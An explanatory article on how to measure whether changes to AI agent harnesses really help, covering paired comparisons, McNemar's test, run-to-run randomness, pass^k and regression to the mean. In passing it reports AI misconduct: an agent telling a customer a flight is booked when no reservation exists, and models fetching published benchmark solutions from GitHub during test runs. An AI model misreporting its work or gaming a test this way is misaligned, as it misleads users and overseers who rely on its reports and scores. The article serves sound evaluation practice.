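# Measuring improvements to AI agents: the same fixed tasks before and after, or real user sessions

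## What an improvement loop is and what its before-and-after score means

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, using tools. A customer-support agent, for instance, reads a complaint, looks up the order, checks the shop's policy, issues a refund and writes back. Developers change their agents constantly and need to know whether each change made the agent better. They can run the agent on the same test tasks before and after the change and compare the scores, which takes little effort and is easy to repeat. Or they can observe how it handles real users' problems, which is closer to what they care about but much harder to interpret. The same change can look like an improvement by one method and a decline by the other.

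Most such changes are edits to the harness, meaning everything around the model that developers can change without retraining it: prompts, notes, tools, memory and control code. According to Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, the same model fails in different ways inside different harnesses, and the amount of text it processes per solved task can vary tenfold. They also cite audits of dozens of harness releases, in which tuning by hand often stalled or broke tasks that used to work. Someone therefore has to check each fix (a change meant to remove an observed fault), because it can easily do harm.

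### Traces, graders and tasks

Each run of an agent leaves a trace, the full record of its messages, tool calls and results. A grader then decides whether the run succeeded. The grader can be a test script, a person or another language model, and many tasks use more than one. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a task in which an agent handles a refund for a frustrated customer. One script checks that the ticket is resolved and the refund processed. Another checks the trace for an identity check, a refund of no more than 100 and a confirmation message. A language model judges from the conversation whether the agent showed empathy, among other things. The scripts are needed because an agent's own account of its work is poor evidence. For example, an agent can tell a customer that a flight is booked when the database holds no reservation.

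A fixed batch is a set of tasks that the team keeps unchanged and runs on both the old and new agent. An organic session is an interaction that a real user started for their own purposes. Nobody designed it as a test, so it has no answer key.

### One loop from start to finish

An improvement loop is the cycle of running tasks, grading them, diagnosing faults, writing a fix and running again. OpenAI's *Build an Agent Improvement Loop with Traces, Evals, and Codex* (2026) is a runnable example. Its agent is a financial analyst that reviews documents about a fictional company up for acquisition. The 24 files conflict on purpose. The board's slides give annual recurring revenue as $43.0 million, for example, while the finance department's controlled figure is $36.9 million. The loop then goes like this:

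1. The agent answers five questions, such as which revenue figure to rely on. Each run leaves a trace and six output files.
2. A reviewer comments on each trace. The example simulates this person with comments already written into the code. A language model adds its own observations.
3. A language model turns the traces and comments into five tests. Each has a rubric for a model judge, and some literal text checks can go with it.
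4. Promptfoo, an open-source testing program, applies the tests to the five answers from step 1. All five pass.
5. HALO, a software package that analyses traces, goes through the harness, traces, comments, tests and results, and produces a ranked list of proposed changes.
6. A coding agent, Codex, receives the list and can edit the harness. Running the same tests on the edited harness is left to the reader as a next step.

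That last rerun is the before-and-after comparison. Here it could not show an improvement, because the score before the fix is already five out of five and can only stay the same or fall. The tests would still be useful for catching anything the fix breaks.

The example has other features that also appear in real loops. The tests come from the same traces they grade. By default one model, GPT-5.5, serves as agent, commentator, test writer, judge and diagnostician. HALO's top recommendation is a "fact ledger" of canonical facts and rules on the topics of the five tests: revenue, cash runway, customer concentration, unsupported metrics and security certification. An agent with that ledger should do very well on the tests, but at most the rules would carry over to the next company it reviews. The simulated feedback also has a small error, a request that the agent mention "rising" cash burn when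 the files give only one burn figure, $2.9 million a month. The description of the generated test repeats the word. OpenAI advises people to check that such tests are accurate and representative before relying on them.

Other published loops divide the work differently. *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* (Mullen and Gunderman, 2026) describes a tighter cycle in which a model rewrites its own prompt until a failing test passes, while the rest of the test suite checks for new failures. In Google's *Driving the Agent Quality Flywheel from Your Coding Agent*, whatever proposes a fix never grades it, and a person approves each change.

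### Reported gain and live gain

Suppose a team tests a customer-support agent for an online shop on a fixed batch of 200 tasks. Each task has a simulated customer, a request and a check of the final state. Before any fix, the agent passes 120 tasks, or 60%. The team reads the 80 failed traces, notices that the agent often issues refunds without checking the return window, and adds an instruction to check it first. When the team reruns the tasks, the agent passes 140, or 70%.

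The team has measured the reported gain, which is the graded score on the fixed batch after the fix minus the graded score before it. Here it is 10 percentage points. The team wants to know the live gain, which is the true change in success that the fix brings in organic sessions, whether or not a grader would detect it.

Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) formalize this distinction in *When Better Gets Worse*. They compare the gain estimated by a test with the gain after deployment, which includes the effects of any reactions to the new agent by people and other programs. They show that if every agent's test score lies within ε of its deployed performance, the estimated gain lies within 2ε of the deployed gain. For the shop, if scores are accurate to within 5 points, the live gain could be anywhere from 0 to 20 points. They also construct cases in which a test is almost perfectly accurate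 across agents in general but gets the direction wrong for every change that the improvement process proposes.

### Four gaps between the two

To see where the difference comes from, imagine three more measurements between the reported gain *R* and the live gain *L*. Let *A* be the average graded gain if the team reran both agents on the same 200 tasks a great many times. Let *T* be the gain in those same runs as a flawless grader would score it. And let *F* be the true gain on fresh tasks of the same kind, which the same people wrote in the same way but which played no part in the fix. Then

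$$R - L = (R - A) + (A - T) + (T - F) + (F - L)$$

This is a telescoping sum: *A*, *T* and *F* each appear once with a plus and once with a minus, so they cancel, and the equation holds whatever the numbers are. Any of the four terms can be negative, and a fix can do more good in real use than on the batch. With invented figures for the shop, it might look like this:

| Gain | What it measures | Points | Gap to the next row |
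|---|---|---|---|
| *R* | One graded run of each agent on the batch | 10 | Chance: 3 |
| *A* | Average of many graded runs on the batch | 7 | Grader: 1 |
| *T* | True success on the batch | 6 | Fit: 3 |
| *F* | True success on fresh tasks of the same kind | 3 | Usage: 1 |
| *L* | True success in organic sessions | 2 | |

**The chance gap** is luck in the particular runs the team happened to see. In *Measure Then Revise*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) ran an unchanged agent 12 times on the retail part of τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations. On 63% of the tasks, the agent passed in some runs and failed in others. This luck averages out to zero unless the team chooses fixes or tasks by their results. A team that tries ten fixes and reports the one with the best score has partly picked the luckiest, and a team that reruns only last week's failures will see some of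 them pass without any fix.

**The grader gap** is the change in the grader's net error between the before and after tests. The net error is the number of runs the grader wrongly passes minus the number it wrongly fails, divided by all runs. If it is the same in both tests, it cancels out of the measured gain. It can change even when nobody touches the grading. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* describes a case in which a newer model had started adding limits to its database queries, which happened to avoid a defect in the test set-up. The defect was present in both tests but had lowered the older model's score more, so much of the newer model's apparent improvement disappeared after an Anthropic engineer fixed it.

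**The fit gap** is how much more the fix helps on these 200 tasks than on others like them. A little of it comes from which tasks happened to be in the batch. The more worrying part arises because the team wrote the fix after reading these failures. The fact ledger in OpenAI's example is a very clear case of this. Sah and colleagues name scoring on the tasks used for optimization as one of three limitations that make published gains hard to interpret.

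**The usage gap** is the difference between a fix's effect on fresh test tasks and its effect on actual users. Customers leave out order numbers, ask for two things at once and give up halfway. They may also respond to the fix itself, for example by asking for more refunds once they hear that the agent grants them. In simulated poker games, Wang and colleagues found that 2.5% of updates that seemed better in testing turned out worse when opponents adapted for one step, and 51.7% did when opponents adapted for eight. Poker opponents are trying to win, though, so the effect should be much milder with shoppers.

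The line between fit and usage depends on what counts as "the same kind" of task, which is hard to decide even within one benchmark. Sah and colleagues found that the retail training tasks in τ-bench always include an order number and never contain a conditional request ("if the blue one is out of stock, then..."). Of the benchmark's test tasks, 9% omit the order number and 40% contain a conditional request.

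Earlier papers have also split a difference in scores into parts. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) studied why image-recognition programs scored lower on a newly collected test set than on the original one. It split the drop into parts due to repeated use of the old test set, differences between the two sources of images, and random error. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) did a similar analysis of a trial in which people used language models to identify medical conditions. The models alone scored 95% on complete cases written by doctors. The score fell to 83% with patient-written queries, 64% with back-and-forth conversation, and 34% when real users made their own decisions. Raman and colleagues warn that the size of each drop depends on the order in which the changes are made. The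 sizes of the four gaps here also depend on order. Their total is fixed, but a team that measured grader error on organic sessions instead of on the batch would get a different grader gap.

Both of those studies concern the level of a score, whereas a before-and-after comparison measures the difference between two scores. If the old and new agents both score 20 points lower with real users than on the batch, the gain is the same in both settings. The gain changes if their scores drop by different amounts, and the new agent's score may well drop more if the team tailored its fix to the batch.

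### Control, relevance and the word "controlled"

With a fixed batch, the team decides what stays the same, so it can attribute a difference in scores to the fix with some confidence. It can also repeat the test on every change without involving customers. Anthropic lists false confidence as a drawback when the tasks don't resemble real usage. Organic sessions avoid this problem because they are real usage, but the requests change from week to week, the signals are noisy and there is no reference answer to grade against. A/B tests, which assign live users at random to the old or the new version, make the comparison fairer, but they take days or weeks and need enough traffic to fill both groups.

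In health research, Cochrane EPOC's *What study designs should be included in an EPOC review*, a guide for reviewers of research on health services, defines a controlled before-and-after study as one that measures outcomes before and after an intervention, both in a group that receives it and in a group that does not. The fixed-batch method is a different design. The comparison group helps show the effect of anything else that happened over the same period, such as a bad flu season. Cochrane EPOC still rates controlled before-and-after studies as having a high risk of bias, because the groups may differ in ways nobody has identified. It strongly discourages reviewers from including before-and-after studies that have no comparison group.

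A team that compares today's score with last month's has no comparison group. Even on the same tasks, the score may have changed because the provider updated the model, a tool changed, or a newer model did the grading. Health researchers would call this an uncontrolled study, and the same applies to comparing real user sessions from the weeks before and after a release.

A hospital cannot return a treated patient to being untreated, but an agent team can usually still run the old agent. Running it again alongside the new one, on the same tasks and with the same grader, lets the team compare the two on each task and rules out the passage of time as an explanation for any difference in their scores. The grader, fit and usage gaps remain.

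## Running the old and new agent on the same tasks

Chance is the easiest to measure of the four gaps between the reported gain and the live gain. To isolate it, suppose the shop's team gets its next fix from a colleague who works on a different agent. The colleague suggests an instruction to repeat the order details back to the customer before changing anything. Nobody wrote or chose this fix with the 200 tasks in mind, so it has no special advantage on them. The team runs each agent once on all 200 tasks. The old agent passes 120 (60%) and the new one passes 136 (68%).

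### Counting the tasks that changed

An unpaired comparison would use only those two percentages. A paired comparison goes through the results task by task:

| | New agent passes | New agent fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old agent passes | 112 | 8 | 120 |
| Old agent fails | 24 | 56 | 80 |
| Total | 136 | 64 | 200 |

The two agents had the same result on 168 tasks. Of the other 32, the new agent passed 24 that the old one had failed and failed 8 that the old one had passed, a net gain of 16 tasks, or 8 percentage points.

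McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947, uses only the tasks that changed. It starts from the assumption that the fix has no net effect. In that case a changed task is equally likely to have changed in either direction, and the 32 changed tasks are like 32 tosses of a fair coin. The exact p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as 24 to 8, in either direction:

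$$p = 2\sum_{i=24}^{32}\binom{32}{i}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{32} \approx 0.007$$

A useless fix would therefore produce a result this lopsided about once in 140 attempts. (This is different from the probability that the fix is useless, which also depends on how often such fixes work.)

The p-value depends on how many tasks changed result as well as on the net gain. If 44 tasks had newly passed and 28 had newly failed, the score would still have risen from 60% to 68%, but the p-value would be about 0.08. Readers can't distinguish these cases if a team reports only the two scores.

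### Why shared difficulty makes the comparison more precise

The p-value doesn't give the size of the gain. For that the team needs a confidence interval, and Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out how to calculate one. Give each task a score of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. With *n* tasks, the variance of the measured gain is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat d) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(s_{\text{new}}) + \mathrm{Var}(s_{\text{old}}) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(s_{\text{new}}, s_{\text{old}})}{n}$$

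The covariance measures how much the two agents tend to pass and fail the same tasks. For the shop, the two variances are 0.2176 and 0.2400 and the covariance is 0.1520, so the numerator is 0.1536. Dividing by 200 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 2.8 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured gain, from about 2.6 to 13.4 points.

If the team ignores the pairing and treats the results as if each agent had faced a separate set of 200 tasks, the covariance term disappears and the standard error rises to 4.8 points. The interval then runs from about −1.4 to 17.4, so the team can no longer use the same 400 runs to rule out that the fix made the agent worse. An unpaired comparison would need about 600 tasks per agent to match the precision of the paired one.

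The covariance arises because the same tasks tend to be easy or hard for both agents. Miller splits each score into the agent's long-run success rate on that task and a random part, the luck of a particular run. Luck in the old agent's run is independent of luck in the new agent's, so only the success rates can be correlated, and they usually are. A customer returning an unopened kettle is easy for both versions of the shop's agent, and a customer who paid partly by gift card and received half the order is hard for both. With separate sets of tasks, one agent might by chance get more of the gift card cases, which can't happen when both agents run on the same tasks.

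Pairing should help especially when the change is a small edit to a harness, since most tasks stay about as hard as they were. Miller recommends pairing even for unrelated models, because it requires no extra data when both have already answered the same questions.

### The same agent, run twice

Some of the 32 changed tasks would probably have changed without any fix. A language model draws each token (a word or part of a word) at random, weighted by probability, and an agent's later steps depend on everything it wrote and read earlier. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) gives an example from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems. Two runs of one agent produced the same first 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run searched a single file and put its change in the wrong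 place. The second searched a whole directory, found the right place and solved the task.

Both runs used temperature 0, which in principle makes the model always choose its most probable token, but rounding errors and the way servers group requests still cause differences between runs. Bjarnason and colleagues ran twelve set-ups ten times each on all 500 tasks, about 60,000 runs in total. The best and worst scores for the same set-up differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and temperature 0 did not reliably reduce the gap. A published improvement of 2 or 3 points, based on one run of each agent, could easily be luck.

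Much of the randomness doesn't show up in overall scores, because tasks that flip from pass to fail offset tasks that flip the other way. *Agent Self-Improvement with Frozen Weights* (Mitra and Saluja, 2026) cites an analysis of published results on the retail part of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, in which 33% to 55% of task verdicts flipped across four identical trials. The 63% that Sah and colleagues found on τ-bench came from 12 trials, and more trials give each task more chances to flip. A task that an agent passes 90% of the time gives mixed results in 18% of pairs of trials, 34% of sets of four and 72% of sets of twelve.

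Fewer results change when only two runs are compared. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in three coding harnesses on SWE-bench Verified, and repeated many of the runs with nothing changed. On the 45 hardest tasks, repeating a run changed the result on a median of 13% of the tasks. Replacing the whole harness also changed 13%, while replacing the model changed 26%.

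One of their comparisons shows how a single run can make chance variation look like a harness effect. With the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on about 445 easier tasks, the three harnesses finished within 0.2 points of one another in the first run. In the second, one harness scored 3.4 points below another, with a p-value of 0.024 even after correction for multiple comparisons. Over both runs, the difference was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

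The shop's team can measure how much results vary by chance by running the old agent twice on the same tasks. Suppose the results of 24 of the 200 tasks change, about 12 in each direction. Then the 8 tasks that newly failed after the fix may have failed by chance, and a developer who reads their traces may find no damage from the fix. The rerun also tests the set-up. If many more results change in one direction than the other, the set-up probably differed between the runs. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a null test of this kind, which compares two samples from the same model.

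### Passing once and passing every time

Repeated trials also show whether an agent succeeds consistently. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* trials at a task succeeds, and pass^k (pronounced "pass hat k") is the probability that all *k* succeed. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k because a customer-service agent has to handle the same kind of request correctly again and again, whereas a programmer with good tests can discard failed attempts and keep the one that works.

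If a task has *n* trials and *c* of them succeed, the estimates are

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}, \qquad \text{pass}^k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The benchmark's score is the average over tasks. If an agent succeeds in four of five trials of a task, 6 of the 10 pairs of trials contain two successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 0.6. Every pair contains at least one success, so the estimate of pass@2 is 1. For *k* = 1, both measures equal the ordinary success rate.

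Two agents with the same success rate can score very differently on these measures. Over four trials, an agent that always passes the same 60% of tasks and always fails the rest would score 60% on both. An agent with a 60% chance of passing each task would score 97% on pass@4 and 13% on pass^4. Real agents fall in between. One set-up that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 34.4% of tasks in a single attempt, 52.9% in at least one of five attempts and 15.5% in all five.

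Even very strong models score much lower when they have to be right every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants. On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly. The strictest measure is the probability that a model answers all four variants correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row. The same five models averaged 85.8% on this measure.

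The drop would have been larger if every question had the same 97% chance of a correct answer, because 16 correct answers in a row would then happen only about 61% of the time. The models did better because their errors were concentrated in a few questions. Averaged over all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong in all six tries, and half from questions that it got right only in some. Kelly and colleagues used single questions without tools, so the figures don't carry over directly to agents, which can go wrong at many more steps.

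The choice of measure can change how large a gain looks. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind on the 16-answer measure. A team should choose its measure before it sees the results. For the shop, the ordinary success rate makes sense as the main measure, because each customer has one conversation. Pass^k is also useful for common requests that the agent must not get wrong even one day in ten.

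### More trials or more tasks

Suppose each agent attempts each task *K* times and the team averages the results for each task before comparing. Miller's formula for the variance of the measured gain becomes

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat d) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\omega^2 + \frac{\sigma_{\text{old}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{new}}^2}{K}\right)$$

Here σ² is the average variance due to luck within a task, and ω² is the variance between tasks in the true effect of the fix. Adding tasks shrinks both terms, but running more trials per task shrinks only the σ² term.

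The shop's rerun provides rough values for both. An agent with success rate *x* on a task has a luck variance of *x*(1 − *x*), and two trials give different results with probability 2*x*(1 − *x*). The variance due to luck is therefore half the share of tasks that change in an unchanged rerun, or 0.06 for the old agent. If the new agent is equally erratic, luck accounts for 0.12 of the total of 0.1536 and leaves 0.0336 for ω². The team can then compare ways of spending its budget:

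| Tasks | Trials per task, each agent | Total runs | 95% interval around the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 400 | ±5.4 points |
| 200 | 5 | 2,000 | ±3.3 points |
| 200 | 20 | 8,000 | ±2.8 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 2,000 | ±2.4 points |

Running more trials on the same 200 tasks cannot shrink the interval below ±2.5 points, because the fix helps with some kinds of request and not others, and 200 tasks are a limited sample of those kinds. Running 1,000 tasks once each gives an interval slightly narrower than ±2.5 points.

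Repeating trials can still be worthwhile, because someone has to write and check each new task, while another trial takes only computing time. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that when researchers compare two models on the same questions, random variation in the models' answers usually adds more noise than the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be significant without pairing, and by about 8 with it. Averaging over many answers as well as pairing lowers the threshold to between 2 and 4 points.

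Trials of the same task form a cluster, because they share its difficulty and tend to go the same way. Counting five trials on each of 200 tasks as 1,000 separate tasks therefore makes the interval too narrow. In the shop's example, it would be ±2.4 points instead of the correct ±3.3. The same mistake affects McNemar's test, so *Harness or Model?* (2026), a comparison of coding harnesses on 80 tasks, reports a version that adjusts for clusters. A simpler remedy is to average each task's trials and then calculate the interval over tasks, as Liu and Han do.

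Tasks can form clusters too. If the shop's 200 tasks are 40 situations with five different customer names each, they contain much less information than 200 unrelated tasks. Miller found that accounting for clusters made the standard error up to three times larger on reading tests with many questions about the same passage. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) handles this for coding tasks by repeating the analysis with one result per software repository.

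All this limits how small a gain a batch can detect. With 200 tasks, and about 16% of them changing result as in the example, the shop's comparison will detect a true gain of 8 points about four times in five. A true gain of 3 points would need about 1,400 tasks to be detected as often. Liu and Han calculated that 445 tasks were enough to detect a difference of about 5 points four times in five, but that with 45 tasks they would have detected even a 13-point difference only about half the time. If a small batch shows no significant gain, that is only weak evidence that the fix does nothing.

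Bjarnason and colleagues calculated that, with typical randomness on SWE-bench Verified, detecting a 2-point improvement takes about 9 full runs of each agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36. These numbers account only for random variation between runs on the benchmark's 500 tasks, not for the possibility that another 500 tasks would have given a different result.

### What has to stay the same

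Pairing removes the effect of task difficulty, but the two agents must also run under the same conditions. For the shop, the team has to freeze the following:

- The exact version of the model and its settings. A product name isn't enough. Before Kelly and colleagues began their main tests, Google withdrew Gemini 3.5 Flash and sent requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash.
- Every part of the harness except the fix, including the other prompts, the memory and the limit on the length of a response.
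- The tools and what they can reach. In early runs with web access, Liu and Han found that 71% of trials with DeepSeek and Qwen models had fetched the published solution from GitHub. They discarded those runs and cut off the network.
- The state of the environment at the start of each trial. If one trial's refund stays in the database, the next trial is a different task.
- Limits on time, steps, memory and processing power.
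- The simulated customer, which is usually a language model itself and therefore needs a fixed version and fixed instructions.
- The tasks and the grader, including the grader's model and prompt. Mitra and Saluja kept to version 1.0.1 of the τ²-bench software because scores from version 2.0.0, released in October 2026, are not comparable with those from earlier versions.

Some of these can have as much effect as a typical fix, even though they sound like technicalities. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks. The engineers kept the model, harness and tasks the same and changed only the computing resources. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limits on resources than with strict ones.

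Two things caused the increase. Under strict limits, the system stopped 5.8% of runs for reasons such as a brief spike in memory use, compared with 0.5% when there were no limits. Moderate extra resources prevented some of these stoppages, but most of the affected runs still failed, so the score barely changed at first. Beyond about three times the recommended resources, the agents began to solve tasks in ways that had been impossible before, for example by installing large software packages, so the benchmark was testing something slightly different. Anthropic advises scepticism about leaderboard differences of less than 3 points unless the set-ups are known to match.

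Resetting the environment does not make an agent's results repeatable. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of office work in business software, restores the software to the same state before each run, and on one task the score still ranged from 0 to 0.679. Freezing the conditions is meant to expose both agents to the same kind of random variation.

The team also needs a rule for runs that crash, and should write it before seeing any results. Liu and Han exclude trials lost to infrastructure faults but count a trial that reaches its time limit like any other. This seems right for a before-and-after comparison, because a server failure has nothing to do with the fix, but customers would notice if the new instruction made conversations so long that they ran out of time. When a trial is missing for one agent, the paired comparison has to leave out that task for the other agent too. Even a well-funded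 developer can lose tasks this way. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI ran only 477 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks when it tested o3 and o4-mini, because of infrastructure problems.

### Why the old agent should run again

Reusing last month's score for the old agent would halve the cost, but it could skew the comparison because some of the conditions listed above are outside the team's control and can change within a day. Anthropic's engineers noticed, without formally measuring it, that success rates vary with the time of day, probably because the model responds more slowly when many people are using it. If the old agent ran on a quiet Sunday and the new one on a busy Monday, the difference in their scores may partly reflect how busy the model was.

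The team should run the old agent and then the new one on each task before moving to the next, so that slow servers and unannounced updates affect both about equally. The same grader should mark both sets of results in one session, ideally without knowing which agent produced each result.

An old score is also only one draw from a range of possible scores. If the team remembers it because it was unusually low, a rerun would probably give a higher one even without a fix. Often the team has kept only the total, which makes a paired comparison impossible. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends recording at least the task, the trial number, the versions of everything involved, the budget, the outcome and the full configuration of the harness for each run. If the old agent scored 60% last month and now scores 66% on the same tasks, the team can use these records to look for what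 changed.

A change of model calls for a new comparison, because a fix that helps one model may do nothing for another. Liu and Han found that the harness OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below its two rivals with the model Qwen3.8-27B. It scored 14 points above one of those rivals with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on a harder set of tasks. The low score was associated with responses that reached the length limit, because OpenCode doesn't ask the model to continue when that happens. An instruction that compensates for one model's tendency to cut corners could likewise become useless, or a nuisance, after the next upgrade.

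### Precise about this batch

With enough trials, the reported gain *R* will almost equal the average graded gain on the team's 200 tasks, which is *A* in the breakdown of the four gaps. But more trials don't bring *A* closer to the live gain. For example, if the grader passes conversations in which the agent promised a refund and never issued it, running more trials won't correct that error.

The paired interval of 2.6 to 13.4 points allows for some variation between tasks, but only by treating the 200 tasks as a random sample from a larger population. Miller states this assumption and describes the population as hypothetical. People wrote the shop's tasks instead of drawing them at random from customers' requests, so the larger population is at best the other tasks that the same people might have written. If nobody wrote a task about a customer who loses patience when the agent repeats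 the order details back, the comparison cannot show how often the fix drives such customers away.

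## Testing a fix on the tasks that exposed the fault

Most fixes come from reading failures, though the instruction to repeat the order details did not. The shop's team wrote its return-window instruction after reading the traces of 80 failed tasks, then tested it on a batch that included those 80. Such a test can make the fix look better than it is. Some of the tasks failed by chance and would have passed on a rerun even without the fix. The fix may also contain details of those tasks that are useless or harmful on others.

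### Failures that go away by themselves

Suppose the 200 tasks are of two kinds. The agent has a 90% chance of passing each of 100 easy tasks and a 30% chance of passing each of 100 hard ones. On average it passes 120, the same 60% as before, and fails 80. If the team now reruns only those 80, with the same agent and no fix, about 30 of them pass:

| Kind of task | Tasks | Fail in the first run | Of these, pass when rerun |
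|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (90% chance) | 100 | 10 | 9 |
| Hard (30% chance) | 100 | 70 | 21 |
| Total | 200 | 80 | 30 |

This is regression to the mean, the tendency of results picked for being extreme to be less extreme when repeated. The team picked these tasks because they failed, so their first runs had more than their share of bad luck, which there is no reason to expect again. If the team had added a useless instruction between the two runs, it would believe that it had repaired 30 tasks. Adding them to the 120 earlier passes would raise the score by 15 points, to 75%. A significance test would make this false improvement look more convincing. McNemar's test on the 80 tasks alone would give a p-value of about two in a billion, because 30 tasks newly passed and none newly failed.

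The effect is larger if the team reruns each failed task up to three times and stops at the first pass. About 56 of the 80 will then pass.

Rerunning the whole batch avoids the bias. About 30 of the old failures pass, but about 30 of the old passes fail, and the total stays near 120. The two numbers are equal on average for any mixture of tasks, because a task with pass probability *p* has the same chance, *p*(1 − *p*), of going from fail to pass as from pass to fail.

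The size of the effect depends on how erratic the agent is. If *m* is the average success rate over the tasks and *v* is the variance of the success rates between tasks, then

$$P(\text{pass when rerun} \mid \text{failed}) = m - \frac{v}{1-m}$$

Here *m* is 0.6 and *v* is 0.09, which gives 0.375, so 30 of the 80 failures would pass when rerun. The share would be 60% if every task were equally hard, since *v* would then be zero, and it would fall to zero if every task always had the same result. The agent in the previous section, whose results changed on only 24 tasks in an unchanged rerun, would pass about 12 of its 80 failures. The agent in this example is less consistent, but still realistic. Over four trials it would give mixed results on about 55% of its tasks, the top of the range that Mitra and Saluja cite for τ²-bench.

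Many teams build their batch from failures, for example by turning customers' complaints into tasks. Rerunning the whole batch with only the new agent can then overstate the fix, because every task was picked for having failed and the old agent might pass some of them on a second try. The team should rerun the old agent on the same tasks and compare the new agent with that run, not with the original failures. If the old agent passes 30 of the 80 and the new one passes 45, the fix has gained 15 passes.

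### Plain retries as a baseline

Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?*, measured the effect on real software bugs. Their agent, which used GPT-5.4 mini, made 449 valid attempts at 75 bugs in Python projects, and 181 of those attempts failed. They retried each failure in five ways. One used only the original prompt. The others added the transcript of the failed attempt, a lesson the model had written about it, a digest of the error messages, or both the lesson and the digest.

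The plain retry fixed 54 of the 181 failures, or 29.8%. The lesson and digest together fixed the most, 72. Anyone who had tried only that version would have credited the notes with all 72 fixes, although the plain retry produced three quarters as many. Retries with the four kinds of notes fixed between 5.5 and 9.9 percentage points more of the failures than the plain retry, but none of these gains was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The failures were a mixture, much like the shop's, with 63 unfixed in all five retries and 17 fixed in all five.

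On very hard tasks, rerunning an agent fixes few of its failures. *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) collected 536 failed runs of three multi-agent systems on web tasks. Up to three complete reruns repaired only 6.9% of them. Asking the system to reflect on its mistakes (4.3%) or adding a second agent as a critic (3.7%) did no better.

Luan and colleagues also did the reverse, repeating each of 54 successful runs three times with the same settings. Of the 162 repeats, 85 failed. A team that retested only its successes would have seen the success rate fall from 100% to 48% with nothing changed.

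A pass on a rerun doesn't guarantee a sound answer. One task asked how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve between 2014 and 2023, and the pages the system retrieved did not contain the observations needed to answer. In a rerun, the system answered 30%, with a note that the figure rested on general historical patterns, and the grader accepted this answer.

### Fixes that fit the tasks too closely

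Running the old agent again helps account for luck, but it doesn't reveal whether a fix is too specific to the test tasks, because a fix that encodes their details will work on them every time. Suppose all the failed refund tasks in the shop's batch involve clothes, which customers can return for 30 days, and the team's instruction tells the agent to refuse any refund after 30 days. The agent will do well on the batch, but in real use it will wrongly refuse refunds for headphones returned after 30 days but within their 60-day window.

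*Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* (Jin, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a very clear case in a benchmark of multiple-choice mathematics. The same answer option appears in 53 of the 124 test questions and is correct every time. An automatic procedure wrote a skill (a document of instructions for the agent) from the agent's runs on training questions, and the skill included a rule for picking that option. With Qwen3.5-9B, accuracy on the 53 questions rose from 11.2% to 71.5%, but on the other 71 it fell from 52.7% to 43.7%. Across all 124 questions, accuracy rose from about 35% to 56%, which would look excellent to anyone who saw only the total. The test questions were not the ones used to produce the skill, but they came from the same benchmark and had the same quirk.

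Fixes can also fit one model too closely. Jin and colleagues applied a skill tuned on Qwen3.5-9B, unchanged, to the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol. On a set of questions about supplied texts, the score dropped from 62.0% to 13.6%. The model's responses still contained a correct answer about as often, but the skill led it to fill the answer field with a worksheet of extracted facts.

*BenchTrace* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how far a lesson from one failure carries over. It gave agents a record of a failed episode, then tested them on the same episode, on a different episode of the same subtask, and on a different subtask. On Jericho, a collection of text adventure games, scores with Qwen3-32B fell with each step away from the original episode. When agents were tested on a different subtask straight after the lesson, all the learning methods scored below an agent that had learned nothing.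 The harm weakened as agents saw more varied episodes between the lesson and the test.

### Rewriting the harness or simply trying again

In harness evolution, a model runs the whole improvement loop without human involvement, rewriting the harness after each round. Developers of such methods have often reported final scores on the same benchmark that guided the rewriting. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared harness evolution with plain repetition and then tested it on unseen tasks.

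They used Terminal-Bench 2.1, a corrected version of the benchmark of command-line tasks, with 89 tasks and three models: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini. Every method began with the same minimal harness, whose only tool runs shell commands, and had a budget of five attempts per task:

- Parallel sampling makes five independent attempts with the unchanged harness and submits one.
- Sequential refinement makes five attempts in a row, each with a summary of the one before.
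- Harness evolution attempts every task once per round for five rounds, and rewrites the shared harness between rounds.
- Harness scaling does the same but rewrites the harness separately for each task.

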